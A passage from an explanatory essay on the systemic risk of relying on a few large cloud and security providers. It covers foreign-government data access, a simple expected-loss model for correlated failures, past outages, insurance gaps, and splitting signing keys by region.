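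Governments outside the United States have a further worry, since the three largest providers are American. In 2025 an executive of Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate inquiry, under oath, that he couldn't guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French consent. A government could also order a provider to cut off a foreign customer. For its power grid or army, a country may prefer a somewhat weaker defence that it controls to a stronger one that another government can switch off. Buterin's objection to central defenders is similar, but it concerns a hostile AI rather than a lawful order.

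### Common small failures and rare large ones

In the invented example of a managed provider with 400 clients, hiring the provider was worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of a provider-wide attack stayed below 4%. The example assumed that a breach costs a client the same whether or not everyone else is hit. Suppose the same percentages apply to moving to the cloud, but a failure that hits every customer costs each of them k times as much as an isolated one. Moving then reduces an owner's expected loss only if the yearly chance of such a failure is below 4%/k. If k is 5, the chance must be below 0.8%, or once in 125 years on average.

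The best estimate of k depends on who does the repairs. In Amazon's outage, the provider fixed everything and most customers lost a few hours, so k was probably below 1, and even frequent failures of that kind may be tolerable. After CrowdStrike's mistake, thousands of organisations needed technicians on the same morning. An attack that destroyed customers' data through the provider would be worse still. A hospital whose systems fail can normally send patients to a nearby hospital, but not if that hospital's systems have failed too.

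Insurance would cover little of a loss on that scale. Lloyd's estimated in a 2018 report, cited by Aldasoro and colleagues, that policyholders would lose between $6.9 billion and $14.7 billion if one of the three largest providers went offline in the United States for three to six days. Crowdfund Insider's *AI enabled Cyber Threats Pose Growing Risks to Financial Stability* says that insurers limit what they pay for a single event that spreads through a shared cloud service, and that about 99% of the world's economic damage from cyber incidents is uninsured.

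Several providers are safer than one if the damage grows faster than the number of victims. For example, if harm is the square of the number of owners hit, a single provider serving 1,000 owners causes 1,000,000 units of harm each time it fails. If four providers serve 250 owners each, each failure causes 62,500 units. If each of the four is as likely to fail as the single provider, there are four times as many failures, but the expected harm is a quarter as large. The benefit disappears if the four share a supplier, or if an essential service needs all four to work.

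A provider can get much of the benefit of separate ownership by dividing its own systems. It can give each region its own signing keys, replace them automatically, and send every update to a small group of machines before the rest. The key Storm-0558 stole would have been far less useful if it had opened only one region's consumer mailboxes, and only for a few weeks. Customers can keep a separate backup and practise working without the cloud, but they can't limit what a stolen key can open.
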